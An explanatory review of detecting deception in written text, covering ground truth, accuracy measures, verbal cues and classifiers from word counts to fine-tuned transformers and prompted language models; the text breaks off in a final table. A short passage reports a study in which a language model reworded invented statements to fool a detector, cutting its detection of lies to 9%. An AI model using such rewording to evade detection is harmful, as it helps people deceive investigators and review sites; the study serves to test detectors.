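# Detecting deception in text with neural and transformer models: what the cues are and where they fail

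## What a text-based lie detector has to decide

Text-based deception detection tries to tell from written words alone whether their author means to mislead. The better-known lie detector is the polygraph, which John Larson introduced at the Berkeley Police Department in 1921. It monitors a person's bodily responses, and a human operator interprets the readings, as Constâncio, Tsunoda and colleagues (2023) explain in their review *Deception detection with machine learning*. A text-based detector takes only a text, such as a statement, a review or a news article, and returns a verdict or a score. Most such detectors are machine-learning models, and many of the newer ones are transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT, ChatGPT and other language models. A reliable detector could be useful to investigators weighing a suspect's account and to websites that host customer reviews.

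### Belief and fact

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the author thinks is false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition in its review of 25 years of research. Passing on false information that one believes to be true is therefore not deception. Philosophers usually also require the attempt to succeed. On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Detection research counts the attempt because a text doesn't show whether its readers believed it.

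A claim is factually accurate if it matches the world, whatever its author believes. The encyclopedia takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery to mislead them. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's statement is true even though he lied. The same sentence covers four cases, depending on whether Gris is in the cemetery and whether the speaker believes he is.

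| "Gris is hiding in the cemetery" | Gris is there | Gris is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Sincere and true | Sincere and false (an honest mistake) |
| The speaker disbelieves it and wants the guards to believe it | Deceptive yet true (Sartre's case) | Deceptive and false (the ordinary lie) |

The words are identical in all four cells. A fact-checker who knows where Gris is can tell which column the sentence belongs in, but nothing in the sentence shows which row. A deception detector has to identify the row, so it can only work if people who are lying write, on average, a little differently from people who are not. Researchers call such a measurable difference a cue.

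Real texts don't always fit the table, because a text can deceive even when most or all of its statements are true. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) imagine a writer who correctly describes the Colosseum as an ancient amphitheatre and then adds that the writer's family owns a secret passage into it. Most of that text would pass a fact-check, but the text as a whole is deceptive. Palters are true statements that the speaker believes and uses to mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before. Most philosophers would not call her answer a lie, but it is still an attempt to deceive, and checking it against the facts would not expose it.

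### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Research papers use words like "deceptive", "fake" and "false" for at least four kinds of label, and a detector built for one kind may not work for another.

The task closest to the everyday idea of lie detection is judging personal statements, such as accounts of past events, opinions, alibis and plans. The label is meant to show whether the author believed what they wrote. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, for instance, participants wrote either a truthful or a deceptive statement about their weekend plans. Other researchers have asked people to argue for and against their own view of abortion or the death penalty.

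The label in fake-review detection depends on whether the writer had the stay, meal or product that the review describes. The standard dataset comes from *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011). The researchers paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, one dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. Each worker had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review. The worker also got the address of the hotel's website, so a fake review could easily describe the rooms correctly. For the truthful half, the researchers took 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels and discarded those that had fewer than five stars, were very short, were not in English or came from first-time reviewers. They then chose 400 of the remaining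 2,124 that were similar in length to the fakes. The dataset labels these reviews truthful because they passed the filters, but nobody confirmed that their writers had stayed at the hotels.

In false-news detection, the label applies to a claim or an article and is supposed to reflect whether the content is accurate, which is the distinction in the table's columns. A reporter who repeats a false rumour in good faith has written false news without deceiving anyone, and a propagandist can mislead by carefully selecting accurate facts.

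Machine-text detection, or provenance detection, classifies a text as written by a human or a machine. These labels don't show whether the text is true or meant to deceive, since a language model can write an accurate product description and a person can write a fraudulent one. Loconte and colleagues excluded both false news and machine-text detection from their review as separate research domains. They also excluded lies told by language models, where the difficulty is saying what a model "believes".

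### From labelled texts to a verdict

Whatever the label means, researchers usually collect labeled texts, convert each one into numbers, train a classifier on some of the texts and test it on the rest.

The hotel reviews make a simple example. In one version of their detector, Ott and colleagues counted the words and pairs of adjacent words in each review, which turns the review into a long list of numbers, *x*. A training algorithm called a support vector machine then found a weight for every word and word pair. The verdict on a new review is

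sign(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. In plain terms, the program multiplies each count by its weight, adds everything up, and calls the review truthful or deceptive depending on whether the total is above or below zero. To test the classifier, the researchers divided the data into five parts, each with all the reviews of four hotels. They trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. This is cross-validation, and dividing by hotel meant that the classifier never met a test hotel during training.

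A modern pipeline replaces the word counts with representations from a pretrained language model. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) a transformer called ModernBERT on 4,542 personal stories labelled as recalled or invented, and kept another 505 for testing. One can also prompt a large language model for a verdict without fine-tuning it, but measuring the accuracy of its verdicts still requires labelled texts.

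### Where the labels come from

This procedure depends entirely on the ground truth, meaning the labels a dataset treats as correct and how anyone came to know them. The term comes from remote sensing, where it meant checking on the ground what an aerial image appeared to show. Researchers can rarely check a lie this way. Loconte and colleagues graded the ground truth in 289 research reports, and the results were poor.

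In the best grade of data, the ground truth is clear and verifiable. Participants describe an object or video that the researchers have also seen, or they take part in a mock crime, such as a staged theft, and then give an account of it. The researchers can check each statement against the facts. Only 36 of the reports, about 12%, had data of this quality.

In a larger group of 110 reports (38%), researchers told some participants to lie and others to tell the truth, then labelled each text by the instruction. These labels are clear but not verifiable, because they assume that people did as they were told. That assumption is doubtful, since people asked to tell the truth may include invented details, and people asked to lie often draw on real experiences. Velutharambath and colleagues instead had participants report their own beliefs and derived the labels from those.

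In another 75 reports, about 26%, the researchers inferred which texts were deceptive. The inference can be fairly direct, as in a widely used set of court transcripts labeled according to the evidence and the verdict. These labels can still be wrong, because courts make mistakes and a guilty defendant can say many true things on the stand. The inference is weakest when crowd workers, experts or research assistants read a text and mark it as deceptive if it seems so to them.

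In use, a detector would face lies that people choose to tell, for their own reasons and with something at stake, but these are the lies researchers can least often verify. Researchers can be more certain who is lying in a laboratory, but participants there lie because they were asked to. The choice between these sources also affects the results, because reported accuracy varies with how reliable the ground truth is.

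### Measuring a detector

The standard measures are easiest to see in a real case. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 of the hotel reviews, half of them fake. Their percentages for the second student work out to these counts:

| | Student said "truthful" | Student said "deceptive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful reviews | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Deceptive reviews | 65 | 15 | 80 |

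Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (76 + 15) / 160, or 57%. That is slightly better than a coin flip, but it doesn't show that this student judged most reviews truthful. Recall is the share of a class that the judge identifies correctly. It is 76/80, or 95%, for truthful reviews and 15/80, or 19%, for deceptive ones. Psychologists often call these two figures truth accuracy and deception accuracy, as in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). Precision is the share of a given type of verdict that is right. This student's "deceptive" verdicts were right 15 times out of 19, or 79%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. For the deceptive class it is 0.30.

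Precision also depends on how common lies are. If the same student, with the same error rates, read 1,000 reviews of which 50 were fake, the student would catch about 9 fakes and wrongly accuse about 48 honest reviewers. Precision would fall from 79% to roughly 16%. Most deception datasets are half lies, presumably unlike most real collections of text.

Models usually produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as truthful. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen truthful text scores higher than a randomly chosen deceptive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC and accuracy can differ a good deal, so a paper that reports only one of them can be badly misleading. When Pfründer and colleagues had a language model reword statements to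 fool their detector, it recognised 96% of the truthful statements but only 9% of the deceptive ones. Accuracy was 46%, below the 50% expected from flipping a coin. The AUC was still 0.77, because truthful statements tended to score higher than deceptive ones even though nearly all the deceptive ones were now above the cut-off.

### How well people do without help

The student in the table was about as gullible as most people. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges without training or aids, who were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of truths and 48% of lies. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave simple lie-or-truth verdicts, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%. Judges who read a transcript were about as accurate as those who heard the speaker, and those who watched silent video were less accurate than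 either.

Results are similar for written text alone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on interview transcripts in which lay judges reached 54.7% accuracy and experts 59.4%. *Building and benchmarking the motivated deception corpus* gathered data from an online game of "two truths and a lie", in which players picked out the lie 35.7% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

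Truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful whether or not they are, is part of the problem. One explanation, truth-default theory, is that people assume honesty because most of what they hear is honest, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to. Bond and DePaulo add that calling a statement a lie means calling somebody a liar, which people are reluctant to do. They remain reluctant even when a machine classifies the statement as a lie first. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), a classifier's accuracy fell from 69% to chance when people could overrule it.

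Human impressions are therefore a poor source of labels. Given 100 truths and 100 lies, annotators who performed at Bond and DePaulo's averages would mark 113 texts as truthful, 52 of them lies, and 87 as deceptive, 39 of them truths. Nearly half the labels in each group would be wrong. A detector trained on those labels could at best learn which texts strike people as dishonest. Adding annotators does not reliably help. A majority vote of the three students who judged the hotel reviews was right 58% of the time, less often than the best of them alone. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

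People detect lies more accurately when they use structured techniques, such as scoring how detailed an account is. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues put accuracy with these techniques at around 70%. Hartwig and Bond's *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) concludes that untrained judges rely largely on valid cues and fail mostly because those cues are weak.

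## Verbal cues to lying and how strong they are

To measure a cue's strength, researchers subtract its average in deceptive texts from its average in truthful ones and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much texts vary. The result is Cohen's *d*, or Hedges' *g* if corrected slightly for sample size. Zero means no difference between truths and lies. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues published *Cues to Deception*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of 158 possible signs of lying, many of them gestures or tones of voice. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* that the median effect across 88 of these was only 0.10, which means the distributions for liars and truth-tellers overlap by 96%.

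### Why lying might change what people write

Most of the verbal cues that researchers look for come from a handful of psychological theories, which Velutharambath and colleagues summarise.

Lying usually takes more mental effort, or cognitive load, than telling the truth. An honest writer mostly retrieves a memory, while a liar has to invent a plausible story, keep it consistent, fit it to whatever the reader may already know and hold back what really happened. With less attention to spare, the liar should write a shorter text with simpler sentences and fewer different words. Exclusive words such as "but", "except" and "without" should become rarer, because separating what belongs in the story from what doesn't takes thought. Verbs of motion should become more common, because plain actions are easy to string together. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) contrasts "I walked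 home" with "Usually I take the bus, but it was such a nice day".

Liars may also want to distance themselves from what they write. People claim ownership of a statement when they use "I" and "my", so a liar who feels guilty or fears the consequences should use these words less, and may write more about other people. A liar who feels guilty could also use more negative words, such as "hate" or "worthless". Newman and colleagues recall the case of Susan Smith, who claimed on television in 1994 that a kidnapper had taken her two children. Before she was a suspect, she told reporters, "My children wanted me. They needed me." FBI agents thought the past tense suggested that she already thought of the children as dead, and she had in fact drowned them. This one case doesn't show how often innocent parents also use the past tense.

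Reality Monitoring began as a theory of how people distinguish their memories of real events from things they have only imagined. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of real events keep traces of sights, sounds, places and times because those events were perceived through the senses, while memories of imagined events carry more traces of the thinking that produced them. Deception researchers applied the idea to other people's accounts. If a lie describes an imagined event, it should contain less sensory, spatial and temporal detail than a true account.

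The verifiability approach is based on liars' strategy rather than on memory. Details make a story convincing, but an investigator can check some of them. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) describes checkable details as things the writer did with a named person, things a named person saw, and things that a security camera, bank card, phone or computer may have recorded. A liar should therefore prefer "I had coffee with a friend" to "I had coffee with Tom and paid by card".

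Information Manipulation Theory, which Steven McCornack set out in 1992, holds that people in a conversation normally expect others to say enough, say what they believe, stay on the subject and be clear. A deceiver covertly breaks at least one of these expectations. Mary's remark about her ex-boyfriend's mononucleosis, for instance, was true but did not answer John's question. Deceptive text should therefore contain omissions, generalisations and vague wording. Software can count vague words, but it can't easily detect an omission without information about what the writer left out, or judge relevance without the question.

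These expectations don't always hold, partly because someone who lies in writing has time to prepare. *On lying and being lied to* examined 242 online conversations and found that liars used fewer words about themselves, as the distancing account would suggest. But they also wrote more words in total, contrary to the cognitive load account, and more sensory words, contrary to Reality Monitoring.

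### Turning words into numbers

Researchers need word-counting software to test these cues on hundreds of texts, and the most common program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The version that Newman and colleagues used compares each word with a dictionary of more than 2,000 words in 72 categories, then reports the percentage of the text that falls in each category. Some categories are small, such as the exclusive category, which had only 19 words, though these made up 4.7% of the average sample. LIWC ignores context, so it counts "sad" as a negative emotion word even in "I am not sad".

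Other cues need other tools. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, and uses the surrounding words to tell "I work" from "after work". Named-entity recognition picks out people, places, dates and times, which serve as a rough measure of specific detail in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*. Readability formulas measure complexity. The Gunning Fog index, for instance, estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

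Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

*Truth or lie* (Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) combined this index with mean dependency distance, the average distance between grammatically linked words. In "The man in the red coat left", the subject "man" and its verb "left" are five positions apart.

Two invented alibis show how the counting works. The café statement reads:

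> I finished work at six and walked to Rosa's Café, but it was already closed. My brother Tom picked me up, and we ate noodles at home without our parents. I heard heavy rain on the roof until about nine.

The town statement reads:

> After work, people usually go out and have a nice time somewhere. That was the plan. We went into town, walked around and went home.

| Cue | Café statement | Town statement | Expected in a lie |
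|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 25 | Fewer |
| Verbs | 6 | 6 | Fewer |
| Exclusive words ("but", "without") | 2 (5%) | 0 | Fewer |
| Motion verbs ("walked", "go", "went") | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (16%) | More |
| First-person singular ("I", "me", "my") | 4 (10%) | 0 | Fewer |
| Sensory words ("heard") | 1 (2.5%) | 0 | Fewer |
| Named people, places and times | 4 | 0 | Fewer |
| Gunning Fog index | 6.3 | 4.9 | Lower |

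Every cue except the number of verbs makes the town statement look like the lie. But an honest person who barely remembers a dull evening could easily have written it, and a careful liar could have written the café statement. Percentages from texts this short are also mostly noise. One word is 4% of the town statement, whereas motion verbs averaged only 1% of the words in Newman and colleagues' samples.

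### Effect sizes in the classic studies

Newman and colleagues collected 568 spoken and written samples from 287 students in five studies. In three studies, students argued for their real view of abortion and for the opposite view. In another, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. In the last, half the students took a dollar from a book, and every student denied taking it. The researchers left out word categories that reflect a text's subject, such as religion or death. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of cues into a probability, on four studies and tested it on the fifth.

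The table gives *d* for the five most useful cues. A positive number means that the cue was more common in truthful statements.

| | Abortion, spoken | Abortion, typed | Abortion, handwritten | Friends | Mock theft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive words | 0.40 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.02 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Third-person pronouns | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | −0.21 | 0.16 |
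| Negative emotion words | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.42 | 0.40 | −0.33 | −0.15 |
| Motion verbs | −0.14 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy when tested on this study | 59% | 59% | 67% | 53% | 48% | |

The averages mostly match the theories, except that liars used fewer third-person pronouns rather than more. But the large effects for "I" and for exclusive words come mainly from the written abortion essays, and accuracy was no better than chance in the studies about friends and the theft. Perhaps people defending their real opinion tend to write "I believe", while people defending someone else's use general arguments. If so, part of the pronoun effect comes from writing opinion essays rather than from lying.

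The paper's equation classified 61% of statements correctly overall and 67% of those on abortion, where human readers got 52% right. The researchers fitted the equation to all five studies and tested it on the same samples, so its accuracy is probably a little overstated. A single cue contributes little. If a statement is one standard deviation above average in exclusive words and average in the other four cues, the equation gives it a 60% chance of being truthful. If all five cues lean towards truth by one standard deviation, the chance rises to 80%, but few statements fit that pattern.

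The evidence on pronouns is particularly mixed. DePaulo and colleagues combined 12 estimates for self-references and got a *d* of 0.01, with individual estimates ranging from −0.91 to 0.86. Newman and colleagues objected that some of the 12 studies had counted words like "I" and "me", while others had counted sentences in which the speaker was the main subject.

*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 79 cues from 44 studies, using only cues that software had counted. On average, liars' language showed more signs of cognitive load, more negative emotion, more distance from events and fewer sensory words. Liars also referred less often to their own thinking, the opposite of what Reality Monitoring would suggest.

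The effects were small, averaging 0.26 across 1,093 individual results, with half at 0.19 or less. Even 0.26 overstates the cues' strength, because the average ignores direction and so counts differences that contradict the theory as support for it. Chance also inflates the average. With 50 truthful and 50 deceptive statements, a cue unrelated to lying will still show an average difference of about 0.16 in one direction or the other.

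Later work has confirmed some cues but not others. Sarzynska-Wawer and colleagues asked 400 Polish speakers to argue both for and against opinions they held strongly, which gave 1,498 usable statements. The lies were shorter and had simpler vocabulary, as the theory of cognitive load would suggest. But they also contained more positive words and fewer negative ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that guilt shows in liars' words. A classifier using these measures reached 60% accuracy. Velutharambath and colleagues found almost no cues when they labelled texts by what the writers said they believed.

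### What an effect size means for accuracy

Loconte and colleagues convert an effect size into the accuracy of a detector that uses only that cue:

accuracy = Φ(*g*/2).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The formula comes from modelling truths and lies as two bell curves with equal spread and centres *g* standard deviations apart. If truths and lies are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the centres. Each centre is then *g*/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, so the share of each curve on the correct side is Φ(*g*/2).

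The average software-counted cue has an effect size of *g* = 0.26, which corresponds to 55.2% accuracy, about one percentage point better than Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges. The median effect of 0.10 in DePaulo's meta-analysis corresponds to 52%. Loconte and colleagues cite a larger pooled effect of 0.49 for checkable details, which corresponds to 59.7%. The effect can be larger still in individual datasets. Verschuere and colleagues used alibis from a Dutch campus, where the liars had just carried out a mock theft of an exam. Trained coders had found an average of 8.3 checkable details in the truthful alibis and 3.5 in the deceptive ones (*d* = 0.69).

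### Judging nothing but detail

Detail is a fairly strong cue, and people can judge it without software. Verschuere and colleagues tested whether people would detect lies better if they considered only detail. In most of their nine studies, judges rated how fully each statement described people, places, actions, objects and times. The researchers then used those ratings to separate truths from lies, a method called the detailedness heuristic. In the two largest studies of the campus alibis, judges who rated honesty directly could not tell truths from lies (*d* = 0.06), while judges who rated only detail gave truthful alibis much higher scores (*d* = 1.11). Across the studies that used detailedness, *d* ranged from 0.75 to 1.86.

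Those values measure how consistently each judge rated a group of truths above a group of lies, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.26. AUC is a better guide for single statements, and it was 0.71 to 0.72. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), so this corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. Accuracy was 65% to 67%. The researchers chose the cut-off in one study and tested it in the other. Both studies used the same 64 alibis, so the test shows that the cut-off works with new judges, but not whether it works with new statements.

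The heuristic also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and accepted a statement as true if they scored it at least 6 out of 10 for detail. They were right 79% of the time, recognising 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies.

Kleinberg and colleagues later found a much weaker effect. Judges rated the detail in 505 of the recalled and invented stories that Pfründer and colleagues also used, and their ratings separated the two kinds with a *d* of 0.30 and an AUC of 0.58. A second study found 0.36 and 0.61, but a language model had first reworded the invented stories to fool a classifier. The effect may have been weaker because the people who invented stories worked from short summaries of events that had really happened to others, so they didn't have to make everything up. The true stories were also longer, averaging 311 words against 275 (*d* = 0.37), so word count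 alone would have separated the two kinds about as well as the judges' ratings did.

### How weak cues add up

Using more cues doesn't necessarily help people detect lies. In two of Verschuere and colleagues' studies, judges who considered only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, while those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory were right 54% and 59% of the time. People find it hard to weigh conflicting cues.

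A computer can add the cues up. Suppose there are *n* independent cues, each with effect size *g* and a standard deviation of 1. Independent here means that among truthful texts, or among deceptive ones, a high score on one cue doesn't make a high score on another more likely. Adding the cues increases the gap between the average truth and the average lie to *ng*, but it increases the standard deviation only to √*n*, because ups and downs in different cues partly cancel. The combined effect size is therefore *ng*/√*n*, or *g*√*n*.

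Automated detectors average about 74% accuracy in Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis. Reaching that accuracy requires a combined effect of about 1.3, which would take 25 independent cues with *g* = 0.26 each (0.26 × √25 = 1.3).

Real cues are rarely independent. In the café statement, one remembered disappointment produced both the name of a place and the word "but". LIWC categories overlap by design, so a single "I" counts as a first-person singular pronoun, as a first-person pronoun and as a pronoun. Longer texts also have room for more of every kind of detail. A second cue that mostly repeats the first brings little new information, and its random variation no longer cancels out. If every pair of cues has the same correlation *r*, the combined effect is

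*g*√(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

The table shows the resulting accuracy when each cue has an effect size of 0.26.

| Number of cues | Independent | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| 25 | 74% | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 90% | 65% | 61% |

However many cues are combined, their total effect cannot exceed *g*/√*r*. With cues of this strength, a correlation of about 0.04 between them is enough to keep accuracy below 74%. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier meta-analytic work that combining cues well can give up to 67.9% accuracy, about what 13 independent cues of average strength would give.

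These limits apply to a plain sum of equally strong cues. A trained model can give more weight to stronger cues and can sometimes use one cue to remove noise from another. For instance, the number of names in a statement may be more informative once the model accounts for the statement's length.

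## How models turn a text into a verdict

However many cues a detector combines, it first has to turn the text into numbers. Four common kinds of detector do this in very different ways. The opening of one of the fake hotel reviews that Ott and colleagues paid for makes a useful example:

> My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary.

### A weighted sum of cues

The simplest detectors reduce a text to a short list of cue counts. Ott and colleagues built one that counted only parts of speech. They scaled the numbers for each review so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps long reviews from getting extreme scores. The squared counts for the example sentence add up to 25, so scaling means dividing each count by 5. As with word counts, the detector then computes *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, this time with one weight for each part of speech. Positive weights point towards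 "truthful". The published weights give this result:

| Part of speech | Count | Scaled (*x*) | Weight (*w*) | *w* × *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possessive pronouns | 2 | 0.4 | −0.303 | −0.121 |
| Proper nouns | 3 | 0.6 | −0.041 | −0.025 |
| Personal pronouns | 1 | 0.2 | −0.098 | −0.020 |
| Prepositions | 2 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| Conjunctions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.094 | 0.019 |
| Past-tense verbs | 1 | 0.2 | 0.041 | 0.008 |
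| Common nouns | 2 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Determiners | 1 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Total | 13 | | | −0.108 |

Before adding *b*, the sentence leans towards "deceptive". Without "my" and "our" the total would be slightly above zero.

A support vector machine uses only the sign of *z*. Logistic regression, which Newman and colleagues used, turns *z* into a probability with the logistic function:

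*p*(truthful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A *z* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.4 gives 60% and 1.4 gives 80%. Each cue shifts *z* by a fixed amount, but it changes the probability less when the other cues have already pushed it close to 0% or 100%.

A model also learns from its training data whether a cue indicates truth or deception. Newman and colleagues found more first-person pronouns in truthful statements, but when Ott and colleagues trained a detector on LIWC categories, "I" became one of its strongest signs of deception. They suggest that fake reviewers stress their own presence to seem credible.

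This kind of detector uses only the features researchers chose to count. "Her lawyer and he lied at the Cook County Courthouse about their alibi" has the same parts of speech as the hotel sentence, so it gets the same score.

### Words and word pairs

An n-gram model counts the words themselves and short sequences of neighbouring words. The hotel sentence contains 13 words and 12 pairs, such as "my husband" and "husband and". For each text, the model lists a count for every word and pair in the training texts, so nearly all the counts are zero.

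Many researchers replace the raw counts with TF-IDF weights (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A common version is

weight = (1 + ln *f*) × ln(*N* / *n*),

where *f* is how often the term occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts and *n* is how many of them contain the term. Suppose that 20 out of 800 reviews contain "anniversary" and 780 contain "the". A single "anniversary" then gets a weight of 3.7 and a single "the" gets 0.025. This works well for finding a text's topic, but it plays down the function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, in which several theories of deception expect to find cues. Some researchers go further. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, deleted common function words, punctuation and digits before computing the weights for detectors of false news and sarcasm.

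A linear support vector machine then chooses the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *b*)).

Here *yᵢ* is +1 for a truthful training text and −1 for a deceptive one. The sum adds a penalty for every text that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets the balance between that term and the sum.

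The most accurate detector in Ott and colleagues' study used words, word pairs and LIWC categories. Six of the 15 features that pointed most strongly to deception occur in the example sentence: "my", "husband", "my husband", "I", "hotel" and "Chicago". Signs of truthfulness included "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location", which the researchers took as evidence that liars have trouble describing physical space. "Chicago" is harder to explain that way. Perhaps travellers posting on a Chicago hotel's page see no need to name the city, while someone asked to make up a review does. If so, this feature reflects how the researchers obtained the reviews.

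Word counts discard most of the word order. "I hated the room but my husband loved it" and "my husband hated the room but I loved it" contain the same words and most of the same adjacent word pairs. Word counts also don't capture that "husband" is closer in meaning to "wife" than to "bathroom".

### Recurrent and convolutional networks

Word embeddings solve the second problem by representing each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. Recurrent networks process the embeddings one at a time, updating a running summary of the text at each word. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with extra controls over what the summary keeps. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter to every group of neighbouring words, which makes them good at detecting short phrases wherever they occur.

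Researchers still use both kinds of model for comparison. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave them embeddings from a transformer, and the LSTM was slightly more accurate on the hotel reviews than a fine-tuned transformer.

### A fine-tuned transformer encoder

A transformer encoder such as BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token an embedding that also reflects its position. A series of layers then revises every embedding according to the others, through a process called attention. For each token *i*, the layer computes a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, all of them lists of numbers. It then calculates how much token *i* should draw on each token *j*:

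*αᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ* · *kₘ* / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the keys. The output for token *i* is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its *α*.

"James" in the example could be a person. If we ignore the other tokens and suppose that the scaled product *q* · *k* / √*d* is 2 for "Hotel", 1 for "Chicago" and 0 for "husband", the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new embedding of "James" therefore draws mostly on "Hotel" and comes to represent a building. Embeddings that depend on the surrounding text are called contextual.

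The encoder has already learned useful embeddings before it meets any lies. In pretraining, a model like BERT practises filling in missing words across a huge collection of text, which requires grammar, topic and some facts about the world. Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer. This usually takes the final embedding *h* of a special marker at the start of the text and computes

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

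where softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then adjusts the classification layer, and usually the whole encoder, to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(correct label of text *i*).

A text adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.3 at 10%, so confident mistakes add the most.

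Encoders keep word order and function words, but often only for part of the text. Pfründer and colleagues cut each personal story to about 500 characters (roughly 100 words) before fine-tuning ModernBERT for two passes through the data. The cut probably removed most of the difference in length between recalled and invented stories. Three other encoders they tried were about as accurate. Haroon's encoder handled at most 256 tokens, while the articles in one of the news datasets averaged 1,127, so its verdict on a typical article depended on the first quarter.

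Some transformers don't need a separate classification layer. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Google's FLAN-T5 to write the label as text.

### A prompted large language model

A prompted model also produces its verdict as text, but without any training on labelled lies. The input is an instruction followed by the statement, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write this as *P*(*τ* | *x*), the probability of token *τ* given the input *x*. To get a score, one can compare the two possible answers:

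*p*(deceptive) = *P*("Deceptive" | *x*) / (*P*("Deceptive" | *x*) + *P*("Truthful" | *x*)).

If the model gives "Truthful" a probability of 0.30 and "Deceptive" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens, the deception score is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Many researchers instead take the answer the model writes. Either way, the result depends partly on how they word the instruction.

Researchers can also put labelled examples in the prompt. Miah and colleagues tried between two and ten, chosen at random or for their similarity to the text being classified. The examples don't change the model's weights, but if they come from the same dataset as the text, they could expose the model to some of that dataset's peculiarities.

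A model can also label cues first and then use them to reach a verdict. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, tested this on 150 games from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only the real one had to answer truthfully. A language model first labelled each exchange for ambiguity, overconfidence, half-truths and contradictions with a signed statement of facts. A second step used those labels to pick the real person. GPT-4 chose correctly 35% of the time when asked directly, compared with 33% for guessing and 41% for the show's judges. The two-step method performed about as well as the judges. Its labels are easy to inspect, but they may not account for the whole decision because the second step also received the conversation.

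The four representations keep different parts of a text:

| | Word order | Function words | Syntax | Topic | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
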